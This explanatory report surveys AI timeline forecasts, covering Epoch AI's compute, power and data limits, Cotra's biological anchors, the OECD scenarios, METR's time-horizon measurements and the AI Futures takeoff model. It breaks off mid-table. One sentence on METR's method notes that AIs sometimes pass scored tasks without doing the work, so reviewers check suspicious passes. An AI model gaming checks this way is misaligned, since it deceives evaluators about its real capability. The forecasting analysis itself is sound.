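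Money is the largest uncertainty in Epoch AI's projection. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the hardware for the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $200 billion, and thought investors would pay if AI companies' revenue kept growing two- to threefold a year. Anthropic's has grown much faster, rising from an annualised $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That makes money easier to raise, but more is now needed. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five of the biggest builders, including Microsoft and Amazon, were on course to start spending more than the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can still borrow, and in August Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's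 case that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading companies. Money has therefore become less of a limit for the next year or two, but more of one for 2029 and 2030.

Chip supply has also grown faster than Epoch AI expected. In 2025 it projected that installed AI computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year, but its later count, which covers all the major chip designers, shows 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) puts the growth of new sales lower, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Despite the growth in supply, chips have become scarcer relative to demand. Renting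 one cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year, and Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

The leading companies have grown faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI scenario, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. For the total to quadruple every year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually. If it spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend over $8 trillion in 2030, equal to nearly 8% of today's world economy.

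Epoch AI thinks such spending would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. This is the best evidence that the current pace will end around 2030. The 2025 report mostly explained why growth could last until then. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, however. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, and each generation would be better than the last.

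Electric power may be the hardest limit to overcome quickly. Under the 2025 projection, the largest training run of 2030 would need about ten gigawatts, more than all but the largest power stations produce. The biggest data centres are now approaching one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, so ten gigawatts would cost $380 billion, almost twice the 2025 estimate for the hardware. Companies can avoid needing a single enormous power supply by spreading a training run over several sites, and they can add solar panels and batteries or their own gas turbines.

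Since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The current record equals 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and two more doublings would bring it to about 6 million in January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then, so the largest known project is behind the trend, though a rival could still overtake it. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so any due to run in early 2029 must already be under way. Electricity supply hasn't stopped growth yet, but most of the increase from one gigawatt to ten has yet to happen.

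Data is the limit that depends most on the kind of work. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training runs could use up all public human-written text before 2030. Images, video and audio might expand the supply tenfold. Models can also write their own training material, which works well when a program can check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek turned problems with checkable answers, totalling tens of millions of tokens (fragments of words), into trillions of tokens of practice for one model. A program can check an accountant's bank reconciliation, but not whether she was right to follow up with the warehouse manager on Tuesday instead of Friday. Training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, so a shortage of text evidently hasn't stopped it. A shortage of good practice material for unspecified work matters more for automating whole jobs, and it would be harder to see in these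 figures.

### How a slowdown changes the odds

A simple example shows how the limits affect a forecast. Assume that the effective compute needed for full cognitive automation is unknown, but equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten factors of ten. At the start of 2027, effective compute is growing by one factor of ten a year. Each year then covers a tenth of the range, so the chance of reaching the milestone in that year is 10%. If growth slows to 0.3 factors of ten a year after 2030, the chance falls to 3% a year.

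The figure of 0.3 assumes that both inputs slow down. If spending stays flat, better chips still add 0.17 factors a year, and algorithmic progress at its present pace adds about 0.45, for a total of roughly 0.6. The total falls to 0.3 only if algorithmic progress slows by more than two thirds. That could happen, because researchers need computing power to test new methods.

| After 2030 | Factors of ten per year | Chance by end of 2030 | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
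|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 1 | 40% | End of 2031 | End of 2035 |
| Spending stops growing | 0.6 | 40% | 2032 | 2039 |
| Algorithms slow too | 0.3 | 40% | 2034 | 2047 |

The chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 is 40% in every row, because the limits only lower the chance in each year after that. A person who says "by 2030 or much later" may therefore still think "much later" is more likely. In the last row, if 2030 ends without the milestone, the median moves from 2034 to the end of 2040.

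The 40% depends on the assumed range. If the requirement lay within the next five factors of ten, the chance by the end of 2030 would be 80%, and if it lay within the next twenty, the chance would be 20%. Forecasters can measure how fast companies are moving through the range but have no comparable way to measure how wide it is.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the range of computation that training might need by comparing AI with the human brain. Her draft report, usually known as "biological anchors", forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She started from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person growing up uses about 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she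 estimated that all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history of animals had used about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much training a neural network would need if it ran on about as much computation as a brain.

Cotra gave each estimate a probability. She then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and the most anyone would spend on a training run, and calculated the chance that a large enough run would be affordable by each year. Her median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

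The comparison with brains drew criticism from the start. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a very poor guide to the amount the other needs. The lowest and highest anchors also differ by a factor of 10^17, so the forecast date depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Training GPT-6 Astra took almost a thousand times the lifetime figure without producing full cognitive automation, so a human lifetime's worth of computation is clearly not enough with present methods. Cotra had given that anchor little weight. Her approach of estimating separately how much computation is needed and how fast AI is approaching that amount has held up better than the anchors, and forecasters who work from computing power still use it. Sarma and colleagues report that such forecasts now centre on the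 2030s.

### What the inputs leave open

AI capabilities don't always improve at a steady rate as inputs grow. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. In its latest trends, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without that feature have improved by 6 points a year. Training compute was growing quickly throughout, so a new way of using it more than doubled the speed of progress on the index. Another such change could make the milestone arrive with less compute than forecasters expect, but they can't assume one will come in time.

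Epoch AI says growth in computing power can't be used to predict when AI will match skilled people at any cognitive task, only to extend the trend for tasks on which AI is already improving. In 2025, it saw little improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. So a task can go from no visible trend to regular use within a year. The 2025 report also listed other weaknesses, including unreliable reasoning, poor use of long documents and difficulty taking consequential actions in the real world. The accountant's job needs all of these skills, and nobody knows how much computing power each requires, or whether more will be enough.

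The assumption that progress will slow after 2030 may also be wrong. If AI systems take over most of the work of improving algorithms, that work could speed up just as hardware growth slows. The world will have plenty of capacity to run these systems. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold over the same period. But a million AI researchers would still have to share the chips they use to test ideas, and adding researchers wouldn't shorten a test that takes a month. The forecasting models with the earliest dates assume that better ideas can largely make up for this shortage of chips.

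### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was more cautious about the same trends. Its working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), based on evidence up to October 2025, describes four scenarios and calls all of them plausible. It assigns them no probabilities, and the experts consulted for it had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

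| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take a person hours, unreliably | Detailed prompts, context and review |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Clear tasks, guidance and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take a month | Broad direction and limits |
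| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, towards broad goals it can revise | Collaboration where necessary |

One of the four is already out of date, because progress did not stall at the level of late 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend. Hobbs and colleagues also expected growth in the computation used to train models to reason, one source of rapid gains, to slow by 2026, but the index shows no sign of a slowdown.

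Only the fourth scenario includes full cognitive automation. In the scenario where progress merely continues, AI in 2030 can work for long stretches and deal with many people on its own, but it still learns poorly from experience and copes badly with messy real situations. Todd thinks another few years of growth at the recent pace would give a good chance of reaching AGI. In the scenario from Hobbs and colleagues, the same growth leads to an AI that can finish a month-long project but still needs someone to choose the project.

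## The length of tasks AI can complete

Hobbs and colleagues describe their scenarios partly by the length of tasks AI can complete, from a few hours to a month. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures this length. Unlike chip counts and spending figures, its results show what finished models can do, and many forecasters extend the trend to estimate when AI could automate nearly all cognitive work. But the trend comes almost entirely from software tasks, and applying it to all cognitive work requires several more assumptions.

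### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can handle, not how long the AI works. When an AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

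METR starts with tasks that a program can score. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest takes a person up to 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task should be a single unit of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, since each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

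METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. The professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Typically about four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no usable timings for a task, an expert estimates its length.

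Each AI attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious passes, because AIs sometimes find ways to pass without doing the work.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of human time. METR's formula can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

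Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the AI's actual passes and failures most likely, giving each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar ones. Solving the formula for t gives the length of task at which the AI succeeds with any chosen probability p:

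t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 50%, this is simply h. For p = 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Take an invented AI with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 2/3. Its 80% horizon is 8 × (1/4)^1.5, or one hour, and the whole curve looks like this:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 32% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

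By the same formula, the AI's 99% horizon is 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The example still shows that an AI's 50% horizon can be far longer than the tasks it does reliably enough for a job like accounting, where someone who got one in five hour-long reconciliations wrong would not keep the job.

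An AI with a 50% success rate usually completes some tasks consistently and fails others consistently. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that an AI's attempts at the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, but an employer who learns which tasks an AI can do could rely on it for those.

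### From two seconds to a working week

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives horizons for later models up to Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the figures for its successor, Opus 4.6. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR.

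METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. METR had added tasks that were much longer and more open-ended than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

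| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
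| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since become shorter, though how much shorter depends on the starting year and on the tasks. METR's January 2026 release compares its original suite of 170 tasks with the newer one:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
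|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time of "about four months" commonly cited in early 2026 matches the 131 days in this table. Newsroom America and Faisal both attribute the four-month figure to METR's original chart, but that chart showed a doubling time of seven months. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update, which means tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

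Part of the speed-up since 2023 comes from METR's choice of tasks. Switching to the newer suite lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper even though neither model had changed. But the doubling time also gets shorter down each column of the table, where the tasks stay the same, so progress itself has probably sped up too. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, also found a speed-up in the original suite, with a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

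A likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in fields such as coding and mathematics and a program rewards correct answers. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. A company that has raised that share from 1% to 50% cannot make another increase that large. The 3.6-month figure reported in November shows no clear sign of a slowdown, but the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks again in between.

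### From a working week to a working year

A working week is 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, or 50 times as long. The horizon has to double 5.6 times to grow that much. Starting from METR's update in late November 2026, the dates are:

| 50% horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
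| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* predicts that AI will become able to complete month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. The date in the first row falls early in that range.

A mistake in the starting value makes little difference. If the true horizon is now 20 hours instead of 40, every date is one doubling later, which is 3.6 months in one column and seven months in the other. Requiring greater reliability delays the dates more. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds for later models, they would reach an 80% chance of completing year-long tasks in mid-2029 or early 2032, 3.3 doublings after reaching a 50% chance.

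There is no agreed horizon that would amount to full cognitive automation, so none of these dates is a forecast of it. The furniture wholesaler's accountant shows why a horizon is hard to choose. If each monthly close of the books counts as a separate task, a horizon of a week or two might cover most of her job. But in March she relies on what the team agreed in November, and her sense of which suppliers tend to send wrong invoices took years to build, so in some ways the job is one very long task. Anyone who uses horizons to forecast a date for full automation, as AI Futures Project does in its model, has to assume a threshold.

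### How much the measurements can bear

By the spring of 2026, METR's 228 tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model passes nearly every task, the results give little information about where it would start to fail. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, going from the low end to the high end would take 13 months.

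The longer tasks in the November update raise the limit, but timing people on them is expensive. Of the 31 tasks in the previous suite that were supposed to take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the lengths across the whole suite are estimates.

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry (2026) measured the errors in METR's task lengths. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks METR lists as longest are disproportionately ones whose length it has overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. Barry's rough correction lowers these models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

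Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task, but on some tasks many people failed. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

The choice of curve matters too, and it can give a better AI a lower score. When Barry altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 had actually failed a few very easy tasks. The formula can fit such failures only with a shallow curve, which then overestimates success on long tasks. When Barry left out the tasks that METR has made public, about 15% of the suite, the horizon fell to just over 7 hours. Nearly all of that drop came from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done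 unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them.

These corrections change the estimated horizons substantially but shift forecast dates only slightly. Cutting a horizon from 12 hours to 7 is less than one doubling, so it delays a forecast by under three months at the current rate. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's tests, horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR's data do not show whether stronger professionals took on the harder tasks. If they did, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

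A more serious problem for extrapolation is that human time may be an uneven scale. METR's formula assumes that doubling a task's length always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and let the data determine a curve f, which is the same for every AI:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

In this version, α is the AI's ability, and f(log t) is how hard a task of length t is for AI systems in general. f was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A small improvement in ability was therefore enough to raise an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, took much more. When Nguyen and Fithian tested both approaches on tasks left out of the fitting, theirs made better predictions.

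The flat stretch mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models the two approaches nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they see no reason for the relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI to stay the same for tasks longer than those METR has used. If month-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than week-long ones, a modest improvement could move the horizon from a week to a month. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall while the models keep getting better.

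Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *General capability*. Degrees Celsius are equal steps, but no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so "exponential" may describe the scale as much as the AI. That is a good reason not to read the chart as a measure of intelligence. The objection matters less for predicting when AI will finish a year-long software project, because the quantity of interest is then human time, but that prediction still depends on the trend continuing.

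Whether it does may depend on why AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. The simplest explanation is that an AI runs the same risk in every hour of work of making a mistake that ruins the task. An AI with a 50% chance on an 8-hour task would then have a 25% chance on a 16-hour one, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's was about a tenth, so a constant risk can't be the full explanation. The risk might fall once an AI is well into a task, which would improve its chances on very long ones. Or each length might include some easy tasks and some nearly impossible ones, which would also make success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) looked for a falling risk in tens of thousands of METR's runs and didn't find one, but doesn't treat this as evidence that it doesn't exist.

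### Horizons outside METR's suite

METR warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not take over every job with an eight-hour day, because the people it times come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. A temp might need a day to reconcile a wholesaler's ledger when the regular accountant, who knows its oddities, needs an hour. An AI that can do the temp's day of work would therefore be doing only an hour of the accountant's work.

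METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They come with complete instructions, involve no other people, and end with a result that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on the messier tasks in the original suite, and METR later found that scores drop substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark built from real software projects, the projects' maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests, mostly for poor code quality or ignoring the project's conventions. In METR's November update, the models did worse on tests of judgement than on coding.

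Horizons also differ between fields. When METR looked beyond its usual tasks, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If horizons grow equally fast in every field, a lagging field can reach software's current level fairly quickly. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind, which would take about two years at 3.6 months per doubling and almost four years at seven months.

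In some fields, though, a horizon means very little. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, where the time a person needs for a task only weakly predicts whether an AI will succeed. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak relationship across a broad range of labour-market tasks. If a ten-minute task can be as hard for AI as a ten-hour one, there is no meaningful length at which success falls to 50%, so a trend in that length can't be used to forecast a date.

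AI has also completed some projects far longer than its measured horizon. Cotra notes that by February 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had ported a large game, though not perfectly. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months, while the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. These projects had unusually precise specifications. A C compiler, for instance, has to follow a published standard, and a developer can test it on existing programs. An accountant deciding which of nine open problems can wait has no such standard to follow.

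The horizon seems to be much shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses Epoch AI's benchmark index to estimate the 80% horizon METR would have measured for the models that OpenAI and Google use internally. The estimates are 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks and 41 times the horizon on Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the same method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make the internal figure about 12 minutes.

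The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The long horizons were converted from another index, not measured by METR, and that index may not be the best basis for the conversion. Anthropic, which has released less of this kind of data, may be ahead of both companies. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, which would make an 80% success rate much harder to reach. If no one can do a tenth of the tasks, an AI has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, impossible tasks would have to be very common to explain a gap this large, and the internal tasks are closer than METR's to the work that full cognitive automation would have to cover.

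A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on internal work grew as fast as METR's, they would trail METR's by about a year and a half. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly, which would put the automation of research work many years behind the dates in the extrapolation. His evidence for the slower growth at OpenAI covers June to October 2026, when METR's horizon would have doubled about once.

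## Models that turn trends into dates

Extending METR's trend to a date assumes that growth continues at its present pace, but spending may slow around 2030, and AI may speed up AI research. Several forecasters have built models that include both effects. AI Futures Project presented the most detailed one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and revised it in August 2026.

### How the AI Futures Model works

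The model follows a single leading AI company and calculates its progress in a loop:

1. The company splits its computing power in fixed shares between training models, running experiments and running AI coders.
2. Training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the company's software gives effective compute, which the model uses as its measure of how capable the best AI is.
3. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding, and it gets more efficient at the parts it could already do.
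4. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments. A more capable AI is also better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill known as research taste.
5. More and better experiments make the software more efficient. That raises effective compute, and the loop continues from step 2.

AI Futures Project runs this loop many times with different values for the uncertain numbers, and the spread of results gives a probability for each year. Data supports only some of the values, and the group describes the rest as "intuitive guesses".

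| Link | Main evidence | Main judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and chips to computing power | Recent growth | When growth slows, and by how much |
| Effective compute to automated coding | Time horizons, uplift or revenue | What level amounts to an Automated Coder |
| Coding to experiments | Researchers' estimates | How soon extra coders run short of chips |
| Effective compute to research taste | A small survey and some early tests | How fast taste improves, and how much good taste is worth |
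| Experiments to better software | Past algorithmic progress | How quickly new ideas get harder to find |
| AI research to all cognitive work | Very little | How far research skill carries over to other work |

There is less evidence for the links lower in the table, and full cognitive automation depends on the last one. AI Futures Project trusts the model more to predict when coding will be automated than to predict what happens afterwards.

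### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) requires. Nobody has built an AC, so the forecasters extend a measurable trend to the level they think one would reach, and the model calculates when the company will reach that level.

In December 2025 they used only METR's time horizon. They have to guess which horizon corresponds to an AC and whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an AC. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length might have an unlimited horizon, in which case the trend would have to curve upwards at some point. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, changing only the assumption about doublings could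 move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

The August revision added two alternatives. One is the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first builds an AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company gives to customers instead of research. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold.

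The other is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Lifland and colleagues give this the most weight. They think the uplift an AC would provide is clearer than the time horizon it would have or the revenue it would bring in. They also expect uplift to stay closer to a steady exponential, so the forecast depends less on a guess about curvature. But uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon.

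All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the same people chose the values for all three, and the methods share the model's assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but acknowledge that they may have leaned toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of a simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift values.

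### The uplift calculation

That simple calculation needs only three numbers. With no help from AI, uplift is 1, so the part that AI adds is U − 1. If this part doubles every d months, the time until uplift reaches the AC level, U*, is:

t = d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The part that AI adds then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. Other values give these dates:

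| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift for an AC | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 20 | 53 | January 2031 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The AC threshold matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's value, adds less than four months. The doubling time matters most in the long run, because the wait grows in proportion to it.

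Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is a compromise. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model, but Lifland and another researcher Kokotajlo respects thought progress was slower. Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always overestimate what AI adds by the same factor, the doubling time is still right and only the starting value is wrong. Cutting the starting uplift from 2 to 1.2 delays the forecast date by about a year.

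A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post raised the more basic objection that AI might produce nothing without human programmers, however much it speeds them up. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the rest. The team works 20 times as fast, which meets Kokotajlo's threshold, but if the company fired its engineers, it couldn't finish anything that needed the other 5%.

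The full model avoids this problem by assumption. In it, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%, at 105% by default, so AI can do them all at some level of effective compute. AI Futures Project thinks it unrealistic that people would stay better than AI at some important coding task forever. That is plausible, but the uplift trend doesn't indicate how long the last few per cent will take. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, suggests that AI's judgment and alignment could become the bottleneck if they improve more slowly than its technical skill, because engineers would still have to check work that AI had written almost instantly.

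The full model also lets growth speed up as AI takes over more of the research, so it gives earlier dates than the formula. The forecasters then adjust its output for whatever they think it leaves out. Their overall forecasts for the AC in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
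| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier. Halstead thought the model too confident and cut its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. The three had built the same model and read the same evidence, but their dates for a 90% chance differed by up to forty years. Their forecasts moved closer together in November 2026, when all three came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027.

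### From automated coding to all cognitive work

An AC writes code as well as the company needs, but someone still has to decide what the code should test, so the model tracks research taste separately. It sets the median researcher's taste at the company to 1. A top researcher, roughly the best in a thousand, has a taste of about 3.7 and so makes about 3.7 times as much progress from the same number of experiments. AI's taste rises with effective compute, and AIs replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs. This helps only a little at first, but speeds up progress considerably once the AIs' taste exceeds that of the best people. An AI that can code and also matches the top researcher's taste is an SAR.

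The number assigned to research taste beyond the human range is a guess. An AI three times as far above the median as the top researcher would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51. No one has observed such a researcher, and AI Futures Project surveyed only twelve people to check the shape of the curve within the human range. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves by about a tenth because of unpublished tests by P-Zero Research. In early results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, though only on research problems with checkable answers.

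Even with excellent AI researchers, a limited supply of chips for experiments holds the company back, because it makes each extra coder less useful than the last. In the model, a hundred times as much coding labour is worth only about ten times as much, even before accounting for the supply of chips. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Whether progress can still accelerate without new hardware depends on a contest between taste and the growing difficulty of ideas. If S is software efficiency and R is research effort, the model's rule for how fast S grows is:

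growth rate of S = R / S^β

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of chips and no further gains from coding, R rises only because better software improves AI's taste. If each doubling of S brings m doublings of taste, R is proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). When m is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

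A small difference between m and β has large effects. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| m − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
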